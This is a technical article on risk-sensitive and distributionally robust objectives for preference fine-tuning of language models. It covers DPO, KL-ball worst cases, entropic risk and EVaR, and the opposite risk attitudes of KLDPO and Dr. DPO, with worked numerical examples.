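# Risk-sensitive objectives in robust preference fine-tuning of language models

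## Preference fine-tuning, robustness and attitudes to risk

In preference fine-tuning, developers adjust a language model to human judgments about its answers. The usual methods minimise the average error on the collected judgments. Robust preference fine-tuning instead minimises the error on the most damaging dataset within a fixed distance of the collected one. A closely related idea in economics and control engineering, the risk-sensitive objective, gives bad outcomes more or less weight than their probability warrants. For a wide class of objectives, the two ideas are mathematically equivalent, so a training method designed to withstand shifts in the data also implies an attitude to risk.

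### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

The raw material is the preference pair: a prompt, two answers to it, and a label recording which answer an annotator preferred. To turn labels into something a model can fit, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each answer has a hidden numerical reward r, and that the chance of a label depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

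P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)).

When two answers have the same reward, the label is equally likely to favour either one. The better answer has a 73% chance of being preferred if the reward gap is 1, and an 88% chance if the gap is 2. Some labels will therefore favour the lower-reward answer even when the annotator is careful.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on this in two steps. Developers first fit a reward model to the pairs. They then train the language model to produce answers that score high on it, while penalising any departure from the reference model, which is the language model as it stood before preference fine-tuning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the second step as maximising

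E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x is a prompt, y an answer that the trained model π generates, π_ref the reference model, and β the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps π in the region where the reward model is accurate and stops π from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution P has moved from another, Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(z) log( P(z) / Q(z) ), with natural logarithms.

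Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The reference model Q gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the trained model P gives them 80% and 20%. The KL divergence of P from Q is then 0.8 × log(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.1), or about 0.044. If P were an even split, the divergence would be 0.51. KL divergence is not symmetric, and swapping P and Q in the first case gives 0.037. It is infinite if P gives any probability to an answer that Q rules out, so under any finite KL limit the trained model must rule out that answer too.

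Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed, skips the separate reward model. The RLHF objective has a known solution: the best π gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β), so an answer that outscores another by β gains a factor of about 2.7 in relative odds. Read backwards, the same formula expresses the reward through the model. It equals β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone, and that term cancels when one takes the Bradley-Terry gap. What remains is the probability that the model gives to the observed label. Call it p:

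p = σ( β log[π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] ),

where y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. The DPO loss on the pair is −log p, and training minimises its average over the dataset.

Here p is the probability assigned to the preference label, computed from how far training has raised one answer's probability relative to the other's. It is not the probability that the model will write either answer. Before the first training step, π and π_ref are identical, so p is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69 on every pair. The loss is 0.11 at p = 0.9 and 2.30 at p = 0.1, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. With β = 0.1, reaching p = 0.9 requires the ratio of the two answers' probabilities to change by a factor of about 3.5 billion. Such a large change is plausible because an answer's probability is a product over hundreds of word fragments.

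Plain DPO already makes larger updates on misranked pairs. The size of each update scales with 1 − p, so a pair at p = 0.1 has nine times the effect of a pair at p = 0.9. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this factor. But the factor comes from the shape of the logistic loss, and the objective is still an average that weights every pair equally.

### Training against the worst nearby dataset

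Distributionally robust optimization drops the assumption that the training distribution is the right one. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. The set-up is a game. The developer picks the model's parameters θ, an imaginary opponent then picks a distribution P from a permitted set, and the developer pays the expected loss under P. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, play this game with the DPO loss:

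minimise over θ the maximum of E_P[−log p], over all P with KL(P ‖ P°) ≤ ρ.

P° is the distribution that produced the collected pairs, and the opponent can choose any distribution in the KL ball of radius ρ around it. When ρ = 0, the opponent can only choose P°, and the objective reduces to ordinary DPO. When ρ is larger, the opponent can reweight the kinds of pairs that P° contains but cannot add new kinds, since that would make the divergence infinite.

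Suppose that 90% of the pairs come from annotators of type A and 10% from type B, whose prompts and tastes differ. A lopsided model gives p = 0.8 to every A label and p = 0.25 to every B label, while an even model gives p = 0.7 to all of them. The lopsided model has the lower average loss, 0.339 against 0.357. If the opponent has a radius of 0.044, just enough to move the mix from 90:10 to 80:20, the lopsided model's loss rises to 0.456. The even model's loss stays at 0.357, because reweighting equal numbers doesn't change their average, so the even model has the lower robust loss. Past a radius of 2.30, the opponent can put all the weight on B, and the objective becomes the loss of the group with the highest loss.

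### Why robustness came to preference data

Xu and colleagues start from a case where the training population mostly favours one answer and the people who later use the model mostly favour another. There is good evidence that such mismatches exist. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from five countries, which of several answers to everyday prompts they preferred. They also gave the prompts to 21 language models. In English, the models' answers clustered around secular values and self-expression, a region that holds only 41% of the human preference scores.

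The same study suggests that reweighting may not repair the mismatch. Developers usually make preference pairs by sampling answers from a model. In 60 to 80% of cases, a set of four sampled answers contained none that leaned towards tradition, or none that leaned towards physical and economic security. An opponent that can only reweight existing pairs cannot add the missing comparisons.

Label noise is another motive, though estimates of its size vary widely. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab, a tool that flags suspect labels, on five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP. If every flagged label were wrong, SHP's labels would be barely more accurate than coin tosses, so the flags probably mix mistakes with honest disagreement.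 *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews earlier work by language researchers who objected to treating all disagreement as error, since annotators may differ because a question is ambiguous or because their values differ. Individual annotators are also inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that the median annotator in PRISM, a dataset of preference scores, gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they rated.

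Populations also shift after training. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, distinguish changes in the mix of user groups, in the prompts that a group sends, and in the labels that a group would give to the same pair of answers. A robust method has to specify which of these the opponent may change. Xu and colleagues let the opponent alter the whole distribution at once. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) holds prompts and answers fixed and lets only the label probabilities change, on the grounds that developers can keep refreshing prompts and answers, whereas more data is unlikely to settle what people themselves are unsure about.

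These motives can lead to opposite remedies. When the model has a very high loss on a pair, a developer preparing for a shift in population wants the pair to count for more if it comes from an under-represented group, but for less if the annotator clicked the wrong button. Both aims are called robustness. Statistics has the same split. Kuhn and colleagues point out that the optimistic version of the game, in which an ally picks the best distribution in the set, reproduces many of the estimators that statisticians built to withstand outliers.

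### Three attitudes to one gamble

A driver parks without buying a ticket. Nine times in ten nothing happens, and one time in ten an inspector imposes a fine of 100 euros, so the expected cost is 10 euros. The certainty equivalent of this gamble is the sure payment that the driver finds exactly as bad, here the highest ticket price the driver would accept. A risk-neutral driver pays up to 10 euros. A risk-averse driver pays more, say 20, which is the average one gets by treating the fine as if it came one time in five. A risk-seeking driver might stop at 5, and so would turn down a 6-euro ticket that saves money on average. (For prizes the order reverses: the risk-averse person's certainty equivalent lies below the mean.)

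Royset (2022), in *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization*, defines a risk measure as a rule that assigns one number to an uncertain loss, and assigns c to a loss that is certain to equal c. This condition lets us read the number as a certainty equivalent. If a rule assigns 20 euros to the parking gamble, it treats the gamble as equivalent to a sure loss of 20 euros. The expected value also meets the condition, and it is the risk-neutral case because high losses do not raise it if low ones offset them.

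The drivers' weights also apply to the two models above, with the type B pairs as the bad one-in-ten case for the lopsided model:

| Attitude | Weight on the bad 10% | Parking gamble | Lopsided model | Even model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 20% | 20 euros | 0.456 | 0.357 |
| Risk-neutral | 10% | 10 euros | 0.339 | 0.357 |
| Risk-seeking | 5% | 5 euros | 0.281 | 0.357 |

Only the risk-averse weights rank the even model first. They give the lopsided model a value of 0.456, the same value the opponent reached in the game. Royset explains why the values match by comparing two decision makers. Mr. Averse trusts the probabilities but dislikes bad outcomes. Ms. Ambiguous cares only about averages but distrusts the probabilities, so she takes the average under the worst distribution in a set. With the right set, they always get the same number. Royset gives this result first for conditional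 value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction of cases, and then for a broad class of risk measures. For a KL ball, the corresponding risk measure is derived from entropic risk, which weights losses exponentially.

A developer who adopts a robust loss therefore also adopts an attitude to risk, perhaps unintentionally. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) make this choice explicit by training a single model that takes the desired degree of risk aversion as an input. They object to plain averages because very safe answers can offset rare harmful ones. They let the degree of aversion vary because medical advice calls for more caution than creative writing, where too much caution reduces helpfulness and variety.

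An attitude to risk also has to be about some quantity. For the driver, that quantity is money. In robust DPO it is −log p, the error in predicting a label, which doesn't measure the harm an answer could do to a user. A model can incur a higher loss for ranking two harmless poems in the wrong order than for narrowly ranking a dangerous answer above a safe one.

Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, list four places where risk can enter preference training: the prompts, the sampled answers, the groups of annotators, and the rival answers that annotators compare with the model's. In their theory, which uses a squared-error loss related to the DPO loss, risk aversion over groups or rival answers changes the target model. Risk aversion over prompts or sampled answers affects only the course of training and leaves the target for each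 prompt unchanged, so a risk-averse loss does not always produce a risk-averse model. For any robust loss, one has to ask which attitude to risk it encodes and whether that attitude concerns the labels in the dataset or the answers that users will see.

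## How a KL ball of datasets becomes an exponential average of losses

In robust DPO, an imaginary opponent picks the worst distribution in a KL ball. The ball contains infinitely many distributions, but the opponent doesn't need to search them because a short calculation gives the worst one as a formula in the losses. The worst expected loss then follows from the average of the losses' exponentials. The calculation works for any loss and any model, including neural networks, because it concerns only the opponent's choice after the developer has fixed the parameters.

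From here on, P is the distribution that produced the training pairs (written P° in the game above), Q is the distribution the opponent picks, and ℓ(z) is the loss on pair z, which for DPO is −log p.

### Putting a price on divergence

It is easiest to begin without the ball. Let the opponent choose any Q at all, but charge it τ for each unit of KL divergence. It then maximises

E_Q[ℓ] − τ KL(Q ‖ P).

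Write L(z) = Q(z)/P(z) for the factor by which the opponent scales up pair z. Moving a sliver of probability onto z earns ℓ(z) and costs τ(log L(z) + 1), so the cost rises as the pair gets heavier. The opponent stops when no transfer between pairs would earn more than it costs, which means that ℓ(z) − τ log L(z) is the same for every pair. Solving for L gives

Q*(z) = P(z) exp(ℓ(z)/τ) / Z, where Z = E_P[exp(ℓ/τ)].

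Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to one. If one pair's loss is τ higher than another's, the reweighting multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.7. A pair with P(z) = 0 keeps zero weight however high its loss.

So far Q* is only a candidate. To check it, take logarithms in the formula and rearrange:

ℓ(z) = τ log Z + τ log( Q*(z) / P(z) ).

Now average both sides over an arbitrary Q and subtract τ KL(Q ‖ P), which is τ E_Q[log(Q/P)]. The terms in log P cancel, leaving

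E_Q[ℓ] − τ KL(Q ‖ P) = τ log Z − τ KL(Q ‖ Q*).

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. The right-hand side is therefore largest at Q = Q*, and

max over Q of { E_Q[ℓ] − τ KL(Q ‖ P) } = τ log E_P[exp(ℓ/τ)].

The right-hand side is the entropic risk of the loss at temperature τ. Hu and Hong (2013) prove the same result in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* with a longer proof, which treats L as an unknown function and differentiates with respect to it. They note that earlier authors had guessed the solution and then verified it, which is the approach used here.

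The RLHF objective and its solution have the same form, with the reward in place of the loss, β in place of τ, and the language model in place of the opponent's dataset. Robust DPO therefore contains one exponential tilt on answers, controlled by β, and another on preference pairs, controlled by τ.

The risk-seeking version replaces the opponent with an ally, who chooses Q to minimise E_Q[ℓ] + τ KL(Q ‖ P). The same steps give −τ log E_P[exp(−ℓ/τ)], with weights proportional to P exp(−ℓ/τ), so pairs with high losses get less weight than they have under P. Economists usually work with utilities, where low values are bad, so a weight of exp(−utility/τ) is risk-averse. QuantEcon's *Risk and Model Uncertainty*, a lecture on the economic theory, uses this convention throughout.

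The exponential comes from the logarithm in KL divergence, and a different distance would give a different risk measure. According to results that Kuhn and colleagues collect, the worst case under total variation (the largest gap between the probabilities two distributions give to any event) is a weighted average of CVaR and the maximum loss. This holds when the opponent cannot add new outcomes, as in a KL ball.

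### From a price to a fixed radius

Robust DPO sets a limit on divergence and charges nothing below it. Take any Q in the ball and any τ above zero. Since KL(Q ‖ P) is at most ρ,

E_Q[ℓ] ≤ E_Q[ℓ] + τ(ρ − KL(Q ‖ P)) ≤ τρ + τ log E_P[exp(ℓ/τ)].

The second inequality is the result just proved, with τρ added. Every τ therefore gives an upper bound on the loss that the opponent can cause, and minimizing over τ gives the tightest of these bounds.

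The opponent can usually reach it. As τ falls from infinity towards zero, Q* moves away from P towards the highest losses, and its divergence from P grows steadily from zero. Suppose that at some τ the divergence is exactly ρ. Then Q* lies in the ball, both inequalities become equalities, and

max of E_Q[ℓ] over KL(Q ‖ P) ≤ ρ  =  inf over τ > 0 of { τρ + τ log E_P[exp(ℓ/τ)] }.

In the annotator example, where the opponent doubled type B's share to 20%, the matching τ is 1.43. The lopsided model's losses on the two types differ by 1.16, so the opponent multiplies the odds of type B by exp(1.16/1.43) = 2.25, raising them from 1:9 to 1:4.

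There is one exception to "at some τ". If the highest loss has probability κ under P, putting all the weight on it gives a divergence of log(1/κ). For any radius at or above that value, the worst case is the highest loss, and the infimum lies at τ = 0. (The radius of 2.30 past which the opponent could put everything on type B was log(1/0.1).) This matters when a developer applies the formula to small batches. In a batch of N equally weighted pairs, the worst pair has κ = 1/N, so a radius of log N or more reduces the objective to the loss on that pair. With ρ = 3, this happens in any batch of 20 pairs or fewer.

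The formula also removes the inner maximisation over datasets, so the developer can minimise τρ + τ log E_P[exp(ℓ/τ)] over the model's parameters and τ together. This adds one variable to the billions already being trained. Hu and Hong show that this joint problem is convex if the loss is convex in the parameters. A language model's loss is not, so the formula still holds, but minimising it is not guaranteed to find the best parameters.

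Economists and statisticians know the ball's worst case as entropic value at risk (EVaR) at level α = exp(−ρ). Ahmadi-Javid introduced it in *Entropic Value-at-Risk* (2012) from a different starting point, the Chernoff bound on the probability of a high loss:

P(ℓ ≥ t) ≤ E_P[exp(ℓ/τ)] exp(−t/τ).

Setting the right-hand side equal to α and solving for t gives t = τ log E_P[exp(ℓ/τ)] + τ log(1/α), which is the ceiling above with ρ = log(1/α). Minimizing over τ gives the lowest threshold for which the Chernoff bound guarantees that losses reach it with probability at most α. So EVaR at the 5% level is both the worst expected loss over a ball of radius ln 20, about 3.00, and a threshold that at most 5% of losses can reach. EVaR is never below CVaR at the same level.

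This gives a developer one way to interpret ρ, which has no obvious unit. A radius of 1 corresponds to a level of 37%, and a radius of 4.6 to 1%. It doesn't determine which level to choose. Hu and Hong list the lack of practical guidance on the radius among the method's limitations, at least for continuous distributions. Pichler and Schlotter (2018), in *Entropy Based Risk Measures*, use a different convention and set the radius at log(1/(1 − α)), so their 95% is the 5% used here.

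### One bad case in a hundred

Fixing τ and fixing ρ both set the level of caution, and for any single distribution of losses the two can be matched. QuantEcon, following the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, calls them multiplier and constraint preferences, respectively. The lecture shows why a matched pair of values stops matching when the losses change: the divergence the opponent uses depends on the losses when τ is fixed, and the τ that solves the problem depends on them when ρ is fixed.

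Suppose that the loss is 5 with probability 0.01 and 0.1 otherwise. The mean is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.149. At τ = 1,

E_P[exp(ℓ)] = 0.01 × 148.41 + 0.99 × 1.105 = 1.484 + 1.094 = 2.578,

and the entropic risk is log 2.578, or 0.947. The bad case supplies 1.484 of the 2.578, so it has 58% of the weight under Q*. As a check, the expected loss under these weights is 2.92 and their divergence from P is 1.97, and the difference between the two is again 0.95.

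For the ball, take ρ = ln 20. With only two outcomes, the opponent's whole decision is the probability q that it gives to the bad case. It raises q until the divergence uses up the radius:

q log(q/0.01) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/0.99) = 2.996.

The solution is q = 0.768, and the worst expected loss is 0.768 × 5 + 0.232 × 0.1 = 3.86. In the dual problem, the best τ is 0.846, where E_P[exp(ℓ/τ)] is 4.796. This gives the same value, 0.846 × (2.996 + log 4.796) = 3.86.

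Up to this point the ball looks like a somewhat more cautious version of the fixed temperature. The gap opens when the bad case becomes rarer, with both settings left alone:

| Probability of the bad case | Mean loss | Entropic risk at τ = 1 | Its weight on the bad case | Worst case in the ball, ρ = ln 20 | Its weight on the bad case | τ implied by the ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.149 | 0.947 | 58% | 3.86 | 77% | 0.85 |
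| 1 in 1,000 | 0.105 | 0.225 | 12% | 2.71 | 53% | 0.70 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.100 | 0.113 | 1.3% | 2.05 | 40% | 0.56 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.013% | 1.37 | 26% | 0.38 |

At τ = 1, the opponent multiplies the odds of the bad case by exp(4.9), about 134, whatever those odds were, so a sufficiently rare event stays rare. With the ball, the opponent uses all the divergence it is allowed to raise the odds of the bad case, so the multiplier grows as the case gets rarer. It is about 6,600 when the bad case has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and about 350,000 when the probability is one in a million. The opponent's weight on the bad case still goes to zero as the probability does, but only about as fast as 1/log(1/probability).

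The two settings can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose one model has a loss of 5 on one pair in 10,000 and 0.1 on the rest, while a second has a loss of 0.2 on every pair. The entropic risk at τ = 1 is 0.113 for the first and 0.2 for the second, so the first ranks better. The worst-case expected loss over the ball is 2.05 for the first and 0.2 for the second, which reverses the ranking. A developer who tuned τ and ρ to agree on failures that occur once in 100 pairs would not notice the difference until failures became rarer.

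EVaR and entropic risk with a fixed τ also respond differently to the size of the losses. Suppose that training shrinks both losses tenfold, to 0.5 and 0.01, and the bad case again has probability 1 in 100. At τ = 1, entropic risk now gives the bad case 1.6% of the weight, close to its true probability, so the objective is nearly risk-neutral. The KL ball still gives it 77%. Multiplying every loss by a constant multiplies EVaR by the same constant and leaves its worst distribution unchanged. In entropic risk, this has the same effect on the weights as dividing τ by that constant, so the objective becomes less cautious as the losses fall if τ stays fixed.

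Whether the ball or a fixed temperature is better depends on what the rare case is. The ball still gives the case substantial weight when it is so rare that a fixed temperature gives it almost none. This is useful if the case is a real and serious failure, but it also means that a mislabelled pair receives a quarter or more of the total weight even if it is only one example in a million.

### The mean, the maximum and the variance

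Both objectives range from the average loss to the highest loss. Entropic risk tends to the mean as τ grows, since exp(ℓ/τ) is then almost a straight line in ℓ, and to the maximum as τ shrinks. If the highest loss is M and has probability κ, the entropic risk lies between M − τ log(1/κ) and M, so at τ = 0.1 the example above gives at least 4.54. The ball gives the mean at ρ = 0 and the maximum at ρ = log(1/κ). Delbaen (2015), in *Remark on the Paper "Entropic Value-at-Risk"*, states both limits in terms of the level α, with the mean at α = 1 and the worst outcome as α goes to zero.

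Near the risk-neutral end, the loss's variance tells most of the story. The logarithm of E_P[exp(ℓ/τ)] has a series in powers of 1/τ whose coefficients are the cumulants of the loss (the mean, the variance, then a measure of skewness, and so on). Multiplying the series by τ gives

entropic risk = mean + variance/(2τ) + (third cumulant)/(6τ²) + …

For a small ball, put the first two terms into the duality formula and minimise τρ + mean + variance/(2τ) over τ. The best choice is τ = √(variance/(2ρ)), which gives

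worst case in the ball ≈ mean + √(2ρ × variance).

If the loss is normally distributed, every cumulant after the variance is zero and both expressions are exact. The worst distribution is then also normal, with the same variance and a higher mean. With ρ = ln 20, the mean rises by 2.45 standard deviations.

So a fixed temperature penalizes variance, while a ball penalizes standard deviation. If a bad case becomes 100 times rarer, its contribution to the variance falls about 100-fold, but the standard deviation falls only about 10-fold. The table shows a stronger form of this effect. The square root also makes a ball sensitive to very small risks. Halving every deviation from the mean quarters the penalty at a fixed temperature but only halves it in the ball. In QuantEcon's plots of indifference curves, this appears as a kink at the point of no risk when the radius is fixed.

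The variance formulas are unreliable when losses are rare and large. In the example, where the variance is 0.238, the approximation gives 0.161 against a true value of 0.163 at τ = 10, but 0.268 against 0.947 at τ = 1. At τ = 1, the skewness term would add 0.19, more than the variance term does. The approximation for the ball is accurate at a radius of 0.001 (0.171 against 0.172) but not at ln 20 (1.34 against 3.86). Treating exponential weighting as a variance penalty is therefore roughly right for ordinary fluctuations in the loss but badly wrong for rare failures.

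### Losses whose exponential average is infinite

All of this requires E_P[exp(ℓ/τ)] to be finite. It is finite whenever the loss is bounded above, which includes any finite dataset with finite losses. For an unbounded loss, whether it is finite depends on how quickly the probability of high losses falls.

Suppose a loss ℓ is exponentially distributed with mean 1, so that P(ℓ > t) = exp(−t). Its exponential average is 1/(1 − 1/τ) for τ above 1 and infinite otherwise, so a developer who fixes τ = 1 gets an infinite objective. The worst case over the KL ball is still finite because it is an infimum over τ, and some temperatures give finite values. With ρ = ln 20, the worst case is 5.74, reached at τ = 1.21. *Properties of the entropic risk measure EVaR in relation to selected distributions* (2024) gives exact formulas for this distribution and several others, including the gamma and Laplace.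 Can and Gürbüzbalaban (2022) meet the same restriction in *Entropic Risk-Averse Generalized Momentum Methods*, where they study training algorithms with noisy gradients. They work out which step sizes and momentum settings keep the entropic risk finite, and this set shrinks as risk aversion grows.

With heavier tails, such as a power law, the exponential average is infinite at every temperature. Hu and Hong prove that the worst case is then infinite for every positive radius, however small. The reason is that divergence grows only with the logarithm of how unlikely an event is. To move a small probability ε onto losses above t, the opponent pays roughly ε log(1/P(ℓ > t)) and gains at least about εt. Under a power law the first quantity grows like log t and the second like t, so by going far enough out the opponent can cause any loss it likes on a fixed budget. Switching to total variation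 or the Hellinger distance doesn't help, since Hu and Hong show that the same failure carries over to any distance that KL divergence bounds from above. (Heavy-tailed rewards cause a related problem for objectives that seek high values.)

The average computed in a training run is always finite because the data are finite. If the underlying average is infinite, the sample estimate is unstable. It depends mostly on the few largest losses in the sample, and it keeps rising as the sample grows.

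### Where the formulas came from

Researchers in several fields arrived at these formulas for different reasons. In *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, Howard and Matheson (1972) had a decision maker in a multi-step problem maximise the certainty equivalent of the total reward instead of its mean. They assumed constant risk sensitivity, meaning that adding a sure amount to every outcome raises the certainty equivalent by exactly that amount. Apart from the plain mean, exponential weighting is the only form of expected utility with this property. QuantEcon credits the control engineering version to David Jacobson in 1973 and Peter Whittle in 1981, and neither that version nor Howard and Matheson's required any doubt about the probabilities.

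Probabilists usually name the link between exponential averages and KL divergence after Donsker and Varadhan, whose 1975 paper *Asymptotic evaluation of certain Markov process expectations for large time. I. II* studied random processes over long periods. In that theory, KL-type divergences measure how quickly the probability of an unusual long-run pattern shrinks, and exponential averages pick out the patterns that matter most.

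Economists connected the two lines of work. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, consider a decision maker who suspects that their one model of the economy is slightly wrong. They set up one game with a penalty on divergence and another with a limit on it, and show that each game's value is a transform of the other's. In the notation used here, EVaR at radius ρ is the minimum over τ of entropic risk plus τρ, and entropic risk at τ is the maximum over ρ of EVaR minus τρ. They also prove that the game with the penalty leads to the same decisions as risk-sensitive control with no opponent. Their model runs in continuous time with normally distributed shocks, so the correction for risk at each instant is exactly a variance divided by 2τ. They consider the equivalence useful because some of the problems are easier to solve and others are easier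 to interpret.

Ahmadi-Javid's EVaR came from finance and operations research, where it was attractive because a broad class of problems can be solved tractably with EVaR but not with CVaR. The original proof of the link to KL balls covered bounded losses, and a 2012 addendum extended it to losses with finite exponential averages at every temperature. Hu and Hong needed a finite average at only one temperature, so their result covers the exponential distribution above. They also noticed that when ρ = log(1/α), the ball's formula matches one that Arkadi Nemirovski and Alexander Shapiro published in 2006 to guarantee that a system violates a constraint with probability at most α. Ganguly and Křetínský computed both sides of the duality separately for a loss with five possible values in *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026), and the answers agreed to about one part in ten thousand.

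## Two robust forms of DPO with opposite attitudes to risk

Two published methods put a KL ball around a set of preference pairs and train on a reweighted version of the data. Both are called robust, and their formulas differ by little more than a sign, but this makes one method give more weight to the pairs that the model ranks worst and the other to pairs that it already ranks well.

### An opponent and an ally

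Xu and colleagues call their KL version of the robust DPO game KLDPO (they also propose a Wasserstein version). Its opponent weights each pair in proportion to exp(ℓ/τ), and the method is meant to protect against a change in whose preferences count.

The other method is Dr. DPO, short for Distributionally Robustifying DPO. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, designed it to limit the damage from wrong labels. (They also argue that ordinary DPO is already robust to low-quality answers, which is a separate claim.) Their starting point is

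maximise E_Q[h] over all Q with KL(Q ‖ P) ≤ η′, where h = log p.

Here h is the log-likelihood of the label, so it equals −ℓ. The dataset with the highest expected log-likelihood is the one with the lowest expected loss, so the maximisation picks the dataset in the ball that suits the current model best. The resulting loss is

−β′ log E_P[exp(−ℓ/β′)],

with weights proportional to exp(−ℓ/β′). This is the risk-seeking formula, with β′ in the role of the temperature τ. An ally has replaced the opponent.

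Wu and colleagues nevertheless describe Dr. DPO as optimising against worst-case scenarios. The mix-up seems to come from the standard template for robust optimization, which maximises an expected loss over Q. They replace the loss with a log-likelihood but still maximise over Q. They also call a small β′ conservative, because it gives doubtful labels less weight, and a large β′ risk-tolerant. The terms used here for losses are the reverse, so a smaller β′ makes the objective more risk-seeking.

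In Wu and colleagues' toy example, two pairs have log-likelihoods of −0.1 and −1.0, and the second has a flipped label. With β′ = 0.1, the weights are about 2 and 0, where a weight of 1 would leave a pair's influence unchanged. These weights raise the weighted sum of log-likelihoods from −1.1 to −0.2, which lowers the total loss from 1.1 to 0.2, although Wu and colleagues say that they qualify as a worst-case distribution. Reversing the sign in the exponent changes the weights to 0 and 2 and raises the total loss to 2.0. An opponent would choose these reversed weights, which put all the weight on the flipped label.

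The same sign matters for the method's theoretical guarantee. Wu and colleagues state in Theorem 4.2 that the loss under an ideal, correctly labelled distribution O′ in the ball is at most the Dr. DPO loss, plus a correction that vanishes as the sample grows. The proof, in their Appendix B.4, defines the "loss" under O′ as E_O′[h], the expected log-likelihood, and drops the minus sign from the Dr. DPO loss. What it bounds from above is therefore the likelihood. In terms of losses, the bound is a floor:

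E_O′[ℓ] ≥ −β′ log E_P[exp(−ℓ/β′)] − β′η′.

(The last term is missing from the proof, and without it even the lower bound can fail.) In the two-pair example, let O′ be the dataset itself, which lies in every ball. The average loss is 0.55 and the Dr. DPO loss at β′ = 1 is 0.45, so the Dr. DPO loss can't be an upper bound. A low Dr. DPO loss means that the model has a low loss on some nearby dataset, but it doesn't guarantee a low loss on the correctly labelled data.

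Dr. DPO can still do what its designers wanted. Giving less weight to the pairs with the highest losses is sensible if those pairs are mostly mislabelled. But the term "worst case" could mislead a developer into expecting protection for the people whom the model serves worst.

### One family with a signed tilt

Both objectives belong to a family that Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, proposed for machine learning in general. Given N losses and a number t, which they call the tilt, the tilted loss is

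(1/t) log( (1/N) Σ exp(t ℓᵢ) ).

Setting t = 1/τ gives the entropic risk behind KLDPO, t = 0 gives DPO, and t = −1/β′ gives Dr. DPO. As t goes to minus infinity, the tilted loss approaches the lowest loss in the data. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) notes that the tilted loss rises with t. For the same model and data, the Dr. DPO loss is therefore at most the DPO loss, which is at most the KLDPO loss.

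The lopsided and even models from earlier show how much the sign can matter. The lopsided model fits the labels of type B annotators, who supply 10% of the pairs, much worse than it fits the other labels.

| Objective | Tilt t | Weight on type B | Lopsided model | Even model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | −1 | 3% | 0.294 | 0.357 |
| DPO | 0 | 10% | 0.339 | 0.357 |
| KLDPO, τ = 1 | 1 | 26% | 0.422 | 0.357 |

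Only KLDPO favors the even model. Dr. DPO favors the lopsided one by a wider margin than DPO does, because it handles type B's preferences much as it would mistakes.

Li and colleagues prove that, for models that minimise a tilted loss, the highest loss in the data falls or stays the same as a positive t increases, while the average loss rises or stays the same. The variance of the losses also falls as t increases. The proofs cover generalised linear models, such as logistic regression, but not neural networks. Positive tilts are easier to optimise in principle, because the tilted loss is strongly convex if the individual losses are, which need not be true when t is negative.

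One of their experiments is a good precedent for Dr. DPO. They predicted the biological activity of chemical compounds after replacing some of the training values with random ones. With 40% of the values replaced, ordinary training had an error of 2.83 on clean test data. A tilt of −2 cut this to 1.10, nearly as low as the 1.07 they got by training on the clean values alone. With 80% replaced, the errors were 4.74 for ordinary training, 1.68 with the tilt and 1.04 for training on clean values alone. Li and colleagues point out that the noise was random, so a method could still find the pattern in the clean data even when most of the values were wrong. This might not hold for systematic errors, which could leave a pattern of their own.

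Li and colleagues describe an objective that can combine both signs, with one tilt between groups and another within each group. A positive tilt between groups and a negative one within them would give more weight to a badly served group while discounting unusual examples within it. The developer has to know which group each example belongs to, and most preference datasets don't record that.

### How much each pair counts in an update

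The size of a pair's update under DPO scales with 1 − p. KLDPO and Dr. DPO multiply this factor by their exponential weights. Since ℓ = −log p, these weights are powers of p. KLDPO's weight, exp(ℓ/τ), equals p^(−1/τ), and Dr. DPO's weight, exp(−ℓ/β′), equals p^(1/β′). With both temperatures set to 1, the products are (1 − p)/p for KLDPO and p(1 − p) for Dr. DPO.

| p | Loss | DPO: 1 − p | KLDPO: (1 − p)/p | Dr. DPO: p(1 − p) |
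|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.9 | 9 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 |

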